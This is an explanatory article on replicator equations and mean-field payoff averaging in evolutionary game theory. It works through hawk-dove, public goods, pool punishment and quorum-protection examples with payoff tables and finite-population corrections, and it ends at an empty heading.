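# Replicator dynamics and mean-field equations for well-mixed evolutionary games with several strategies

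## What do replicator equations describe?

The replicator equation is a differential equation that describes how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes as more successful behaviours replace less successful ones. It belongs to evolutionary game theory, the study of populations in which a behaviour's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Biologists apply it to animals that inherit their behaviour, and social scientists to people who learn theirs from one another. Its standard form assumes that individuals meet at random, which keeps the mathematics manageable but poorly describes populations whose members interact mostly with neighbours or relatives.

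The subject grew out of research on animal fights. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked which behaviours, once common, could persist against a rare alternative. Their test did not describe how the mix of behaviours in a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced an equation for that change in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, and Schuster and Sigmund named it the replicator equation in 1983. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the same equation had already appeared in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

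### The equation and its parts

A game here is any interaction in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. A strategy is a way of behaving, and a payoff is a number that measures a participant's success, which in biology means offspring and in other fields may be money or something else. The players need not reason about their strategies or payoffs. *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) treats strategies as "behavioral programs" that an individual may inherit or learn.

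Suppose a population uses n strategies, and let x_i be the share of its members who use strategy i. The shares sum to one, so the list (x_1, …, x_n) is a point in a space called the simplex. The simplex is a line segment for two strategies and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle represents a population in which everyone uses the same strategy.

Write f_i for the average payoff to users of strategy i when the population has its current shares, and f̄ for the average over everybody, f̄ = x_1 f_1 + … + x_n f_n. The replicator equation is

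dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

The left-hand side is the rate at which the strategy's share changes. The bracket is the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff, so a strategy gains share when it earns more than the average and loses share when it earns less. The factor x_i appears because new users are the offspring or imitators of existing ones, so a very rare strategy adds few users at first, however high its payoff. Dividing both sides by x_i shows that the share's per-capita growth rate equals the strategy's payoff advantage over the average.

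Taylor and Jonker derived the equation from the number of individuals using each strategy, which also explains why the average payoff is subtracted. Suppose N_i of the N individuals use strategy i, and each N_i grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff, so that dN_i/dt = f_i N_i. The whole population then grows at the average rate f̄. Since x_i = N_i/N, the growth rate of the share is the growth rate of N_i minus that of N, or f_i − f̄. A strategy whose users increase by 2 per cent a year loses share in a population that grows by 3 per cent. Individuals who copy others with higher payoffs can produce the same equation without births or deaths.

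### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so often settle conflicts by posturing and pushing instead of fighting to the death. In their model, two animals contest a resource worth V. A "hawk" escalates until it wins or is injured, and a "dove" flees as soon as its opponent escalates. Injury reduces the loser's payoff by C, which is larger than V. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each earns (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove earns V, and the dove earns 0. Two doves earn V/2 each on average.

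With V = 4 and C = 6 the payoffs are:

| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −1 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 2 |

Let h be the share of hawks. A randomly chosen opponent is a hawk with probability h, so a hawk earns −h + 4(1 − h) = 4 − 5h on average and a dove earns 2(1 − h) = 2 − 2h. The gap between them is 2 − 3h. With only two strategies, the hawks' advantage over the population average is (1 − h) times this gap, and the replicator equation becomes

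dh/dt = h(1 − h)(2 − 3h).

When hawks make up a tenth of the population, they earn 3.5 against the doves' 1.8, and their share rises. At nine tenths, they mostly injure one another and earn −0.5 against 0.2, so their share falls. The two payoffs are equal at h = 2/3, and the population moves towards that mixture from any starting point that includes both types. For other values of V and C, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/C, so hawks are rarer when injuries are more severe.

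Everyone in the stable mixture earns 2/3, a third of what everyone would earn in a population of doves. So the average payoff does not always rise under the replicator equation. Hawks spread because they earn more than the doves around them, and the average falls as they spread.

An online textbook chapter, *Replicator Dynamics*, shows how the population moves towards the stable mixture of 50 per cent doves in one version of the game. If the share of doves starts at 60 per cent, it falls to 56.1 per cent after one unit of time, and if it starts at 40 per cent, it rises to 43.9 per cent. The changes get smaller as the payoff gap closes.

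### The public goods game

Many interactions involve more than two individuals. The standard example is the public goods game, which *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) introduces with an experiment. Six strangers receive ten dollars each and may put money into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six, whether or not they paid in. If everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with thirty dollars. But a player gets back only fifty cents of each dollar he or she contributes. In real experiments, many people contribute at first, but contributions decline over repeated rounds.

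In general, each of the G members of a group contributes either an amount c or nothing. The total is multiplied by a factor r > 1 and divided equally among all G members. In a group with m contributors, a free-rider's payoff is rcm/G and a contributor's is rcm/G − c.

To see what selection does with this, take one player and hold the k = G − 1 co-players fixed, with j contributors among them. By free-riding the player gets rcj/G. By contributing the player gets rc(j + 1)/G − c. Free-riding is better by

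c(1 − r/G),

and j has dropped out. In the six-person example the difference is five dollars, however generous the other five are. In a population that forms its groups at random, contributors and free-riders draw their co-players from the same pool, so the same difference separates their average payoffs. If x is the share of contributors, then

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) c(1 − r/G).

When r is less than G, this is negative for every mixed population, so the share of contributors falls towards zero even if they start as a large majority. If contributors tended to be in groups with other contributors, the two strategies would face different values of j and the argument would no longer hold.

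The condition on r is easy to confuse with the comparison of payoffs within a mixed group, where a free-rider always earns exactly c more than a contributor, whatever the value of r. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, notes that this remains true when r exceeds G, yet contributors then take over the population. With r = 9 in a group of six, a ten-dollar contribution returns fifteen dollars to the contributor. Free-riders in the group earn even more, but each would gain by contributing too. Across the population, contributors earn more on average because every contributor's group contains at least one contribution that a free-rider's group might lack. Hauert therefore makes r < G part of the definition of the game, since without it there is no dilemma.

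### Three properties and the quotient rule

The shares continue to sum to one because their rates of change add up to zero. Adding the equations for all the strategies gives the sum of x_i f_i minus f̄ times the sum of the shares, and both terms equal f̄. Any increase in one strategy's share is therefore matched by an equal decrease in the combined share of the others.

A strategy that is absent never appears, because when x_i = 0 the factor in front of the bracket makes dx_i/dt zero, however high the strategy's payoff would be. A population of only doves stays that way unless a hawk is introduced from outside the model. Sigmund observes that imitation, like genetic selection, produces nothing new, but that mutation would, as would players who can work out the best available reply. So a finding that some mixture is stable holds only for the strategies the modeller included. Under the equation,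 a strategy that is present can become arbitrarily rare but never disappears in finite time, whereas in a real population its last user can die.

Adding the same amount b to every payoff does not change the dynamics. It raises each f_i by b and, because the shares sum to one, also raises f̄ by b, so the two increases cancel in the bracket. The ten dollars that each player receives at the start of the public goods experiment therefore have no effect. Adding 1 to every entry of the hawk-dove table above gives hawks 0 and 5, and doves 1 and 3. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) use these payoffs in *Evolutionary game theory*, and their stable population also has one third doves. The amount b can depend on the current shares, so in a pairwise game one can add a different constant to each column of the table, which is a common way to simplify a problem before solving it.

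Comparing two strategies directly is often easier than comparing each with the average. The growth rate of x_i is the derivative of its logarithm, so

d(ln x_i)/dt = f_i − f̄ and d(ln x_j)/dt = f_j − f̄.

Subtracting one from the other removes f̄ and leaves f_i − f_j as the growth rate of the ratio:

d(x_i/x_j)/dt = (x_i/x_j)(f_i − f_j).

This is the quotient rule, which holds for any number of strategies as long as x_j is not zero. Two strategies may both lose share to a third while the one with the higher payoff still becomes more common relative to the other.

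In the public goods game the payoff difference is constant, so under this rule the ratio of contributors to free-riders shrinks exponentially at the rate c(1 − r/G). With c = 1, r = 3 and G = 6, that rate is one half. A population that starts with 99 contributors for every free-rider reaches equal numbers after about 9.2 units of time, and after another 9.2 it has 99 free-riders for every contributor.

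### What "well-mixed" and "mean-field" assume

Roca and colleagues call a population well-mixed if every individual interacts with every other, or at least has the same probability of interacting with any other. For group games, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) specify in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* that co-players are drawn at random from an infinite population, with no correlation between a player's strategy and theirs. They also require the competition between strategies to be unbiased in the same way, so the assumption fails if individuals play against random strangers but copy only their neighbours.

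"Mean-field" is a term from physics for replacing each individual's actual surroundings with a random sample from the whole population. This is exact in an infinite well-mixed population, where the surroundings are such a sample. Anywhere else it is an approximation, and it can be a bad one. When players interact in groups, the payoff has to be averaged over all the groups a player might join. Calculating the payoff from one "typical" group is safe only when each additional contributor changes the payoff by the same amount.

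An infinite population allows the shares x_i to vary smoothly. In a finite population of size N, they would jump by 1/N each time somebody changed strategy, though one can also read x_i as an expected value over many populations. An infinite population also ensures that everyone faces the same mix of opponents. In a population of ten with five hawks, a hawk has four hawks among its nine possible opponents and a dove has five. This difference disappears as N grows.

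Roca and colleagues list two further assumptions, that there is no mutation and that the rate of change is proportional to payoff differences. They also stress timing, which is easier to overlook. The equation uses each strategy's expected payoff, and individuals average close to that payoff only if they play many times before selection acts. If each animal reproduced or died after a single contest, its payoff would depend heavily on which opponent it happened to meet. In some games, selection this fast changes which equilibria are stable, even though individuals still meet at random.

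### Resting states, Nash equilibria and evolutionary stability

A resting state is a set of shares at which every dx_i/dt is zero. This happens when all the strategies present earn the same payoff. Every corner of the simplex is a resting state because only one strategy is present there.

A Nash equilibrium meets a stricter condition than a rest point. No individual could do better by switching alone, even to a strategy that nobody is using. In symbols, f_i ≤ f̄ for every strategy i, present or absent. The mixture with two thirds hawks is the only population that meets this condition. The all-dove population is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium, because a lone hawk there would earn 4 while the doves earn 2. The all-hawk population is not a Nash equilibrium either, because a lone dove there would earn 0 while the hawks earn −1.

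Every Nash equilibrium of the game is a resting state of the equation. The partial converse, which Hofbauer and Sigmund list among the field's "folk theorem" results, is that every stable resting state is a Nash equilibrium. If a resting state were not a Nash equilibrium, some absent strategy would earn more than the average there, and even a tiny share of the population using it would grow.

However, a state can be a Nash equilibrium without being stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example with two strategies, A and B. Two A-players earn 2 each, and players in any other pairing earn 1 each. A population of only B-players is a Nash equilibrium because a lone A-player would also earn 1. But if the share of A is x, A-players earn 1 + x and B-players earn 1, so A spreads from any positive share, slowly at first, and takes over.

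Maynard Smith and Price's evolutionarily stable strategy closes this gap with an extra condition. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no alternative does better against it than it does against itself, and if it does better against any alternative that ties with it in that comparison than the alternative does against itself. Strategy B fails the extra condition, but the hawk-dove mixture meets it when treated as a single strategy, "play hawk with probability 2/3". A rival that plays hawk with some other probability w earns the same against the mixture as the mixture does against itself. Against the rival, the mixture earns more than the rival does by 3(2/3 − w)², which is positive for every w other than 2/3.

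Taylor and Jonker proved that an evolutionarily stable state is also stable under the replicator equation, apart from certain borderline cases. The converse almost always holds with two strategies but can fail with three, and a counterexample in their 1978 paper shows why. In it, the population is at rest when the three strategies have shares 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. Suppose a small group of newcomers enters, using strategies 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 to 17. On average the newcomers earn slightly more than the residents, so the resting mixture is not evolutionarily stable. But the newcomers who use strategy 2 earn more than those who use strategy 1, and this difference is seventy times the group's average advantage over the residents, so the group does not keep its proportions. The population shifts towards strategy 2 and then spirals back to the resting mixture. The newcomers could keep their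 advantage only by transferring payoff from their strategy-2 members to their strategy-1 members to hold the ratio at 18 to 17. Taylor and Jonker concluded that evolutionary stability also protects a population against that kind of concerted action, while stability under the replicator equation protects it only against individuals who each keep what they earn.

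## How is the average payoff worked out when co-players are drawn at random?

In the hawk-dove game each player meets one opponent, so a hawk's average payoff has two terms, one for each kind of opponent. In a larger group each player has k co-players, who may use any mixture of the n strategies, so the average payoff f_i in the replicator equation has one term for every possible mixture. Each term is the probability of that mixture multiplied by what a player using strategy i earns with those co-players, and f_i is the sum of the terms.

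This section uses a public goods game with three strategies and pool punishment, in which some contributors also pay into a fund for fining free-riders. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, solve it for a well-mixed population before they turn to networks. Contributors (C) pay c = 1 into the common pool, and free-riders (D) pay nothing. Punishers (O) pay 1 into the common pool and a further α = 0.7 into the punishment fund, even if their group has no free-riders. A free-rider with at least one punisher among the co-players pays a fine of β = 1.2, however many punishers there are.

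Groups have five members, so k = 4. With r = 3, each unit contributed to the common pool is worth 3/5 = 0.6 to every member. Suppose 50 per cent of the population are contributors, 30 per cent free-riders and 20 per cent punishers.

### Listing the possible co-players

A co-player composition (k_1, …, k_n) lists how many of the k co-players use each strategy. In the example, (2, 1, 1) means two contributors, one free-rider and one punisher.

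To count the compositions, draw the co-players as dots in a row and insert bars to separate one strategy from the next. The row ••|•|• represents (2, 1, 1), and ||•••• represents four punishers. Every composition corresponds to exactly one such row. With four dots and two bars there are six places, and the number of ways to choose two of them for the bars is 6!/(4! 2!) = 15. In general the row has k + n − 1 places, of which n − 1 hold bars, so the number of compositions is

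(k + n − 1)! / ((n − 1)! k!).

Wang and colleagues describe this count as the number of ways to put k identical balls into n boxes, some of which may be empty. With two strategies, the count is k + 1, since the number of contributors among the co-players ranges from 0 to k. A complete payoff table has one entry for each strategy in each composition, so the table for the punishment game has 3 × 15 = 45 entries.

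### Why the order of the players drops out

A group's composition doesn't show who occupies which position, and in some interactions position matters. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) mentions football teams, which need a goalkeeper in goal, and the lionesses of Etosha National Park. Some lionesses drive prey from the flanks towards others lying in ambush, and hunts succeed more often when they are in their preferred positions. With n strategies and G players, a payoff table that distinguishes every position has n^G entries, which is 243 for three strategies and five players.

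When co-players are drawn at random, every arrangement of the same mix of strategies is equally likely, so the average payoff depends only on the sum of the payoffs over those arrangements. Take a three-player game with strategies A and B, and let x be the share of A. Suppose an A-player earns 5 with an A on the left and a B on the right, but 1 if they swap places. Each arrangement occurs with probability x(1 − x), so the two add 5x(1 − x) + 1x(1 − x) = 6x(1 − x) to the average payoff. A game that paid 3 in both arrangements would add the same amount. *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials* (Duong and Han, 2023) shows that, for any number of players and strategies, only the sum for each mix of strategies enters the replicator equation.

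The argument relies on the arrangements being equally likely. Gokhale and Traulsen note that it breaks down in structured populations.

### The multinomial formula

Because the population is infinite and well-mixed, the co-players' strategies are independent. The probability of drawing two contributors, a free-rider and a punisher, in that order, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.015. Every other order of these strategies is equally likely. Four co-players can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, but swapping the two contributors changes nothing, so there are 12 distinct orders. The composition (2, 1, 1) therefore has probability 12 × 0.015 = 0.18.

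For any composition, the number of distinct orders is k!/(k_1! … k_n!) and the probability of each order is x_1^(k_1) × … × x_n^(k_n). Statisticians call this multinomial sampling. If a_i(k_1, …, k_n) is what a user of strategy i earns with those co-players, the average payoff is

f_i = Σ [k! / (k_1! … k_n!)] x_1^(k_1) … x_n^(k_n) a_i(k_1, …, k_n),

where the sum runs over all the compositions. Duong and Han (2014), in *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game*, reach it by starting from a sum over every ordered list of co-players, of which the example has 3^4 = 81, and collecting the lists that share a composition. The software function EGTtools' *replicator_equation_n_player* carries out the same calculation from a table with a row for each strategy and a column for each composition. If groups varied in size, one would do the sum for each size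 and then average over the sizes.

Many papers on three-strategy games print a formula that looks different. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*, study contributors who monitor a group and expel its free-riders, and they write the weights as a product of two binomial coefficients:

(k choose k_1) × (k − k_1 choose k_2),

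where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. This amounts to choosing which co-players use strategy 1, and then which of the remaining ones use strategy 2. Everyone left over uses strategy 3. Written out with factorials, the product is

[k! / (k_1! (k − k_1)!)] × [(k − k_1)! / (k_2! k_3!)],

and (k − k_1)! cancels to leave k!/(k_1! k_2! k_3!). For (2, 1, 1) the two factors are 6 and 2, which again make 12. So the nested form is the same sum.

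### Pool punishment in full

A contributor with k_C contributors and k_O punishers among the co-players earns 0.6(k_C + k_O + 1) − 1, where the extra 1 in the bracket is the player's own contribution. A punisher earns 0.7 less than that. A free-rider earns 0.6(k_C + k_O), minus 1.2 if k_O is at least one. These are the payoffs in all 15 compositions:

| Co-players (C, D, O) | Probability | C earns | D earns | O earns |
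|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.1500 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3, 0, 1 | 0.1000 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.1350 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.1800 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2, 0, 2 | 0.0600 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 0.0540 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.1080 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.0720 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1, 0, 3 | 0.0160 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
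| 0, 4, 0 | 0.0081 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 0.0216 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.0216 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.0096 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0.0016 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Multiplying each payoff by the probability in its row and adding down the columns gives f_C = 1.280, f_D = 0.972 and f_O = 0.580.

There is a quicker way to the same numbers. On average 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 of the co-players pay into the common pool, which brings every player 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68. A contributor adds 0.6 from his or her own payment and subtracts its cost of 1, which leaves 1.28. A punisher also pays 0.7 and ends with 0.58. A free-rider keeps the 1.68 but risks the fine. A single co-player is not a punisher with probability 0.8, so all four are non-punishers with probability 0.8^4 = 0.41, and the expected fine is 1.2 × 0.59 = 0.71. In symbols:

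f_C = (rc/G)(k(x_C + x_O) + 1) − c

f_D = (rc/G)k(x_C + x_O) − β(1 − (1 − x_O)^k)

f_O = f_C − α.

The average payoff in the whole population is f̄ = 0.5 × 1.280 + 0.3 × 0.972 + 0.2 × 0.580 = 1.047, and the three replicator equations give

dx_C/dt = 0.5(1.280 − 1.047) = +0.116

dx_D/dt = 0.3(0.972 − 1.047) = −0.023

dx_O/dt = 0.2(0.580 − 1.047) = −0.093.

The rates add up to zero, as they should. Punishers are losing share four times as fast as free-riders, and contributors gain all the share that the other two lose. Wang and colleagues call contributors second-order free-riders because they benefit from the punishment fund without paying for it.

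The decline in free-riding is temporary. Without the fine, free-riders would earn c(1 − r/G) = 0.4 more than contributors, so they earn less only while the expected fine exceeds 0.4. That requires punishers to make up at least 10 per cent of the population, and their share is shrinking. Wang and colleagues find that free-riders eventually take over.

### When the average group is enough

The quick calculation for contributors and punishers used only the mean number of paying co-players. The same shortcut works for any payoff that is linear in the counts, meaning that it has the form

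a_i = b_i1 k_1 + … + b_in k_n + s_i,

with a fixed amount b_ij for each co-player who uses strategy j and a constant s_i. Each of the k co-players uses strategy j with probability x_j, so the mean of k_j is k x_j. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and therefore

f_i = k(b_i1 x_1 + … + b_in x_n) + s_i.

A different kind of punishment, peer punishment, meets this condition. A punisher pays α for every free-rider among the co-players, and a free-rider pays β for every punisher. With the same numbers as before, a free-rider has 0.8 punishers as co-players on average, so the expected fine is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. We don't need to consider the 15 compositions separately.

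Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that in an unstructured population a linear public goods game is equivalent to a separate two-player game with each co-player. For example, in the five-player game without punishers, a contributor with j contributing co-players earns 0.6j − 0.4. Four two-player games produce the same total if a contributor gives each partner 0.6 at a cost of 0.1 per game.

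### When the average group gives the wrong answer

The fine in pool punishment is not linear in the number of punishers, because one punisher in a group is enough to trigger the full fine. The average set of co-players consists of 2 contributors, 1.2 free-riders and 0.8 of a punisher. If any positive number of punishers triggers the fine, a free-rider with these co-players earns 1.68 − 1.2 = 0.48. Rounding to the nearest whole-number composition, (2, 1, 1), would instead give a free-rider 0.6 and a punisher 0.7.

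Both methods rank free-riders below punishers, although free-riders' true average payoff is 0.39 higher. With the figure of 0.48, the share of free-riders in the replicator equation would fall at a rate of 0.126, more than five times the true rate. Groups contain almost one punisher on average, but 41 per cent of the groups that free-riders join contain none, and the extra punishers in other groups do not offset this.

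Nonlinear payoffs are probably the normal case outside the laboratory. Hauert and McAvoy quote Archetti and Scheuring's remark that the only linear public goods reported are artificial ones in behavioural experiments. In Hauert and McAvoy's own model, the multiplication factor changes linearly from r_1, when a group has one contributor, to r_G, when everybody contributes, so the pool's total return depends on the square of the number of contributors. A rising factor represents economies of scale, and a falling one diminishing returns.

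With G = 8, c = 1, r_1 = 2, r_G = 8 and 60 per cent contributors, an average of 4.2 of a player's seven co-players contribute. Putting 4.2 into the payoff formula gives a free-rider a payoff of 2.49, but the binomial average over all possible groups is 2.67. The two differ because the formula includes the square of the number of contributors, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, here k x(1 − x) = 1.68.

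In this game, however, the mistake happens to be harmless. The average group also understates a contributor's payoff by 0.18, giving 2.64 instead of 2.82, so the contributor's lead of 0.15 comes out right. With two strategies the replicator equation depends only on that difference. The two errors cancel because the advantage of contributing,

c[(r_1 + 2x(r_G − r_1))/G − 1],

is linear in x even though the payoffs themselves are not. A third strategy with a fixed income would spoil this, since its payoff would contain no error to cancel the others. In pool punishment the errors cannot cancel either, because only free-riders face the fine.

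### A quorum for protection

A model by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, depends even more heavily on the full average. Groups in the model may suffer a disaster in which every member loses L. Each free-rider multiplies the group's chance of escaping by a factor ρ, so a group with d free-riders suffers the disaster with probability 1 − ρ^d. A third type of player, the protector, contributes to the common pool and also pays an operating cost for a protective system. The system works only if the group has at least M protectors, and then it cuts the probability of disaster by a fraction ω for everyone, including free-riders. Li and colleagues give the example of cross-border epidemic surveillance, which is of little use until enough countries take part.

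Their main parameter values are G = 5, M = 2, L = 4, an operating cost of 0.4 and ρ = e^(−1.4), or about 0.25. Suppose again that the shares are 0.5 for contributors, 0.3 for free-riders and 0.2 for the third strategy. The average still covers the same 15 compositions with the same probabilities, but much of it simplifies to short expressions.

Consider first the risk to a contributor when no protection is working. If j of the co-players are free-riders, the group escapes with probability ρ^j. Each co-player independently multiplies the chance of escape by ρ, with probability x_D, or by 1. The average factor per co-player is 1 − (1 − ρ)x_D, and the average over all groups is that number to the power k:

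(1 − (1 − ρ)x_D)^k = 0.774^4 = 0.36.

So the contributor's group fails with probability 0.64. Inserting the average number of free-riders among the co-players, 1.2, would give 0.81.

The comparison between protectors and contributors is simpler still. They pay the same into the pool and face the same co-players. The only groups in which it matters that a player is a protector are those with exactly M − 1 protectors among the co-players, because there the player completes the quorum. The difference in average payoff is therefore

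f_S − f_C = LωΨ − 0.4,

where S stands for protectors and Ψ is the probability that the co-players include exactly M − 1 protectors and that the group would fail without protection. For M = 2 and k = 4,

Ψ = 4x_S[(1 − x_S)^3 − (x_C + ρx_D)^3],

which is 0.26 at these shares. Protectors then earn more than contributors if the system removes at least 39 per cent of the risk.

A protector has exactly one other protector among its co-players 41 per cent of the time, and together they meet the quorum of two. Working out the payoff from the average group of co-players would miss this advantage. That group contains 0.8 protectors, and adding the protector itself makes 1.8, which is short of the quorum. Protection would then never switch on, and protectors would always be 0.4 worse off than contributors.

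The formula for Ψ also shows why protection is hard to start. When protectors are very rare, a protector almost never meets another one, so Ψ is close to zero and the operating cost brings no return. Making the system more effective raises ω but does not help the first few protectors. When nearly everyone is a protector, Ψ is small again, because the quorum is met without any one player and there are few free-riders to cause a disaster. Li and colleagues conclude that a protective system can sometimes persist once it is common but be unable to spread when it is rare.

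### Finite populations

The multinomial formula treats each co-player as a fresh draw from the same shares. In a population of N individuals this is not quite right, because a player cannot be his or her own co-player and nobody can fill two places in a group. The k co-players are a sample without replacement from the other N − 1 individuals. Statisticians call the resulting probabilities hypergeometric. If M_i of those other individuals use strategy i, a composition has probability

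(M_1 choose k_1) × … × (M_n choose k_n) / (N − 1 choose k).

For the player's own strategy, M_i is one less than the number of its users in the population, so different strategies face different probabilities.

Suppose the punishment game is played in a population of five contributors, three free-riders and two punishers. A free-rider's potential co-players are then five contributors, two free-riders and two punishers. Of the 126 ways to choose four of these nine people, 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 give the composition (2, 1, 1), so its probability is 0.32. The probability is 36/126 = 0.29 for a contributor and 30/126 = 0.24 for a punisher. The multinomial formula gave 0.18 for all three.

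Working through the whole sum for populations with the same shares but different sizes gives these average payoffs:

| Population size | C | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Infinite | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

In the population of ten, contributors and punishers lose a little because each has one fewer paying individual among its potential co-players than a free-rider has. Free-riders gain from this but are fined more often, in 72 per cent of their groups instead of 59 per cent, because four co-players drawn from only nine are less likely to include neither punisher. At N = 100 all the corrections are about 0.01 or less. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) averages nonlinear payoffs over binomially distributed co-players and finds excellent agreement with simulations of well-mixed populations, which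 also suggests that the infinite-population formula is accurate for large populations.

The correction matters most when a group takes up a large part of the population. In the ordinary public goods game, a free-rider has k/(N − 1) more contributing co-players on average than a contributor has. Including this difference, contributors earn more than free-riders only if

r > G(N − 1)/(N − G),

instead of r > G. For groups of five, the threshold is 5.02 in a population of 1,000, 5.2 in a population of 100 and 9 in a population of ten. When the group is the entire population, no value of r is high enough. As Hauert and McAvoy explain, everyone is then in the same mixed group, where contributors are always behind by the cost c.

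Some models instead have every individual host a game and invite k others, so each player takes part in several games with different hosts. This makes a difference on a network, but Hauert and McAvoy show that in a well-mixed population it multiplies every average payoff by G and leaves the comparison between strategies unchanged.

### The cost of computing the sum

The number of compositions grows quickly when there are many co-players and many strategies at once:

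| Co-players | 2 strategies | 3 strategies | 5 strategies | 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 70 | 715 |
| 24 | 25 | 325 | 20,475 | 38.6 million |
| 99 | 100 | 5,050 | 4.4 million | 3.9 trillion |

For a fixed number of strategies n and a large number of co-players k, the number of terms in the sum grows roughly as k^(n − 1). Doubling k makes the sum about four times as long with three strategies, but about 500 times as long with ten. A computer must also repeat the sum at every time step, because the strategies' shares of the population have changed.

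Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, looked for ways to do this faster. They use a version of the replicator equation with discrete steps to search for Nash equilibria in games with many players. One of their improvements is to multiply the factor k!/(k_1! … k_n!) by the payoff a_i once and store the result. Neither depends on the shares, so only the powers of the shares then need recalculating. Listing the compositions of the k co-players instead of those of the whole group also saves computation, because the same probabilities then apply to every strategy.

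Large groups also produce numbers that are too big to store in the usual way. With five strategies and 33 players, the number of orders for some compositions exceeds the limit of a standard 64-bit integer. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman avoid this by storing logarithms, which loses very little accuracy. Even in games with hundreds of players, the errors were at least seven orders of magnitude smaller than the range of payoffs. With all their improvements, including graphics processors, they could compute the average payoffs for a four-strategy game with 384 players in less time than the older method took with 12 players. The search for equilibria became roughly ten thousand times faster.

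These methods are for games whose payoffs follow no convenient pattern. Where a pattern exists, algebra can save more time than a better program. In pool punishment with 99 co-players, for example, there are 5,050 possible compositions of co-players, but the expected fine is still β(1 − (1 − x_O)^99), which can be calculated without summing over them.

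## How does the equation arise from individuals who copy one another?

Taylor and Jonker derived the replicator equation from births. Copying leads to the same equation if an individual's chance of switching to another's strategy rises in proportion to the difference in their payoffs. Other reasonable copying rules lead to different equations, and sometimes a different strategy wins.

### Copying in proportion to the difference

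Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, starts from a population of N individuals who each play one game with randomly chosen co-players and get a score. Chance then picks two of them, a focal individual and a model. If the model scored higher, the focal individual switches to the model's strategy with probability

(model's score − focal individual's score)/Δ.

Here Δ is the largest possible gap between the scores of two individuals with different strategies, so the probability never exceeds one. If the model scored the same or less, the focal individual keeps its strategy.

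One such step raises x_i by 1/N if a user of another strategy j copies a user of i, and lowers it by 1/N if the copying goes the other way. In a large population, the chance that a j-user meets an i-model is x_j x_i, and so is the chance that an i-user meets a j-model. Let s_i and s_j be the two scores, and let [z]₊ stand for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. The expected change in x_i is then

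(1/N) x_i Σ_j x_j E([s_i − s_j]₊ − [s_j − s_i]₊)/Δ,

where E means the average over the games that the two individuals might have played. At most one of the two brackets is above zero, and the first minus the second always equals s_i − s_j. The average of s_i − s_j is f_i − f_j. Since the shares sum to one, adding up x_j(f_i − f_j) over all strategies gives f_i − f̄.

Now let N steps make up one unit of time, so that each individual gets one chance to switch per unit on average. As N grows, the steps become smaller and more numerous, their randomness averages out, and what remains is

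dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)/Δ.

This is the replicator equation with a constant that affects only its speed. Fontanari gives the argument for two strategies and calls the proof "admittedly non-rigorous". *Mean Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) does the calculation for any number of strategies.

In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 6, Δ is 4. When hawks make up a tenth of the population, a hawk and a dove who compare scores face four possibilities:

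| Hawk's score | Dove's score | Probability | Chance that the lower scorer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.50 (dove) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 (dove) |
| −1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 (hawk) |
| −1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.75 (hawk) |

A dove that looks at a hawk switches with probability 0.495, and a hawk that looks at a dove switches with probability 0.07. The difference, 0.425, is the gap between their average payoffs (3.5 for hawks and 1.8 for doves) divided by 4. Hawks earn almost twice as much on average, but some still copy doves because they have just lost a fight.

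The same argument covers games in larger groups. Each player meets one set of k co-players and does not calculate an average over the possible group compositions. The multinomial average f_i appears in the equation because a large population contains players in every kind of group, in multinomial proportions.

### Comparing average payoffs

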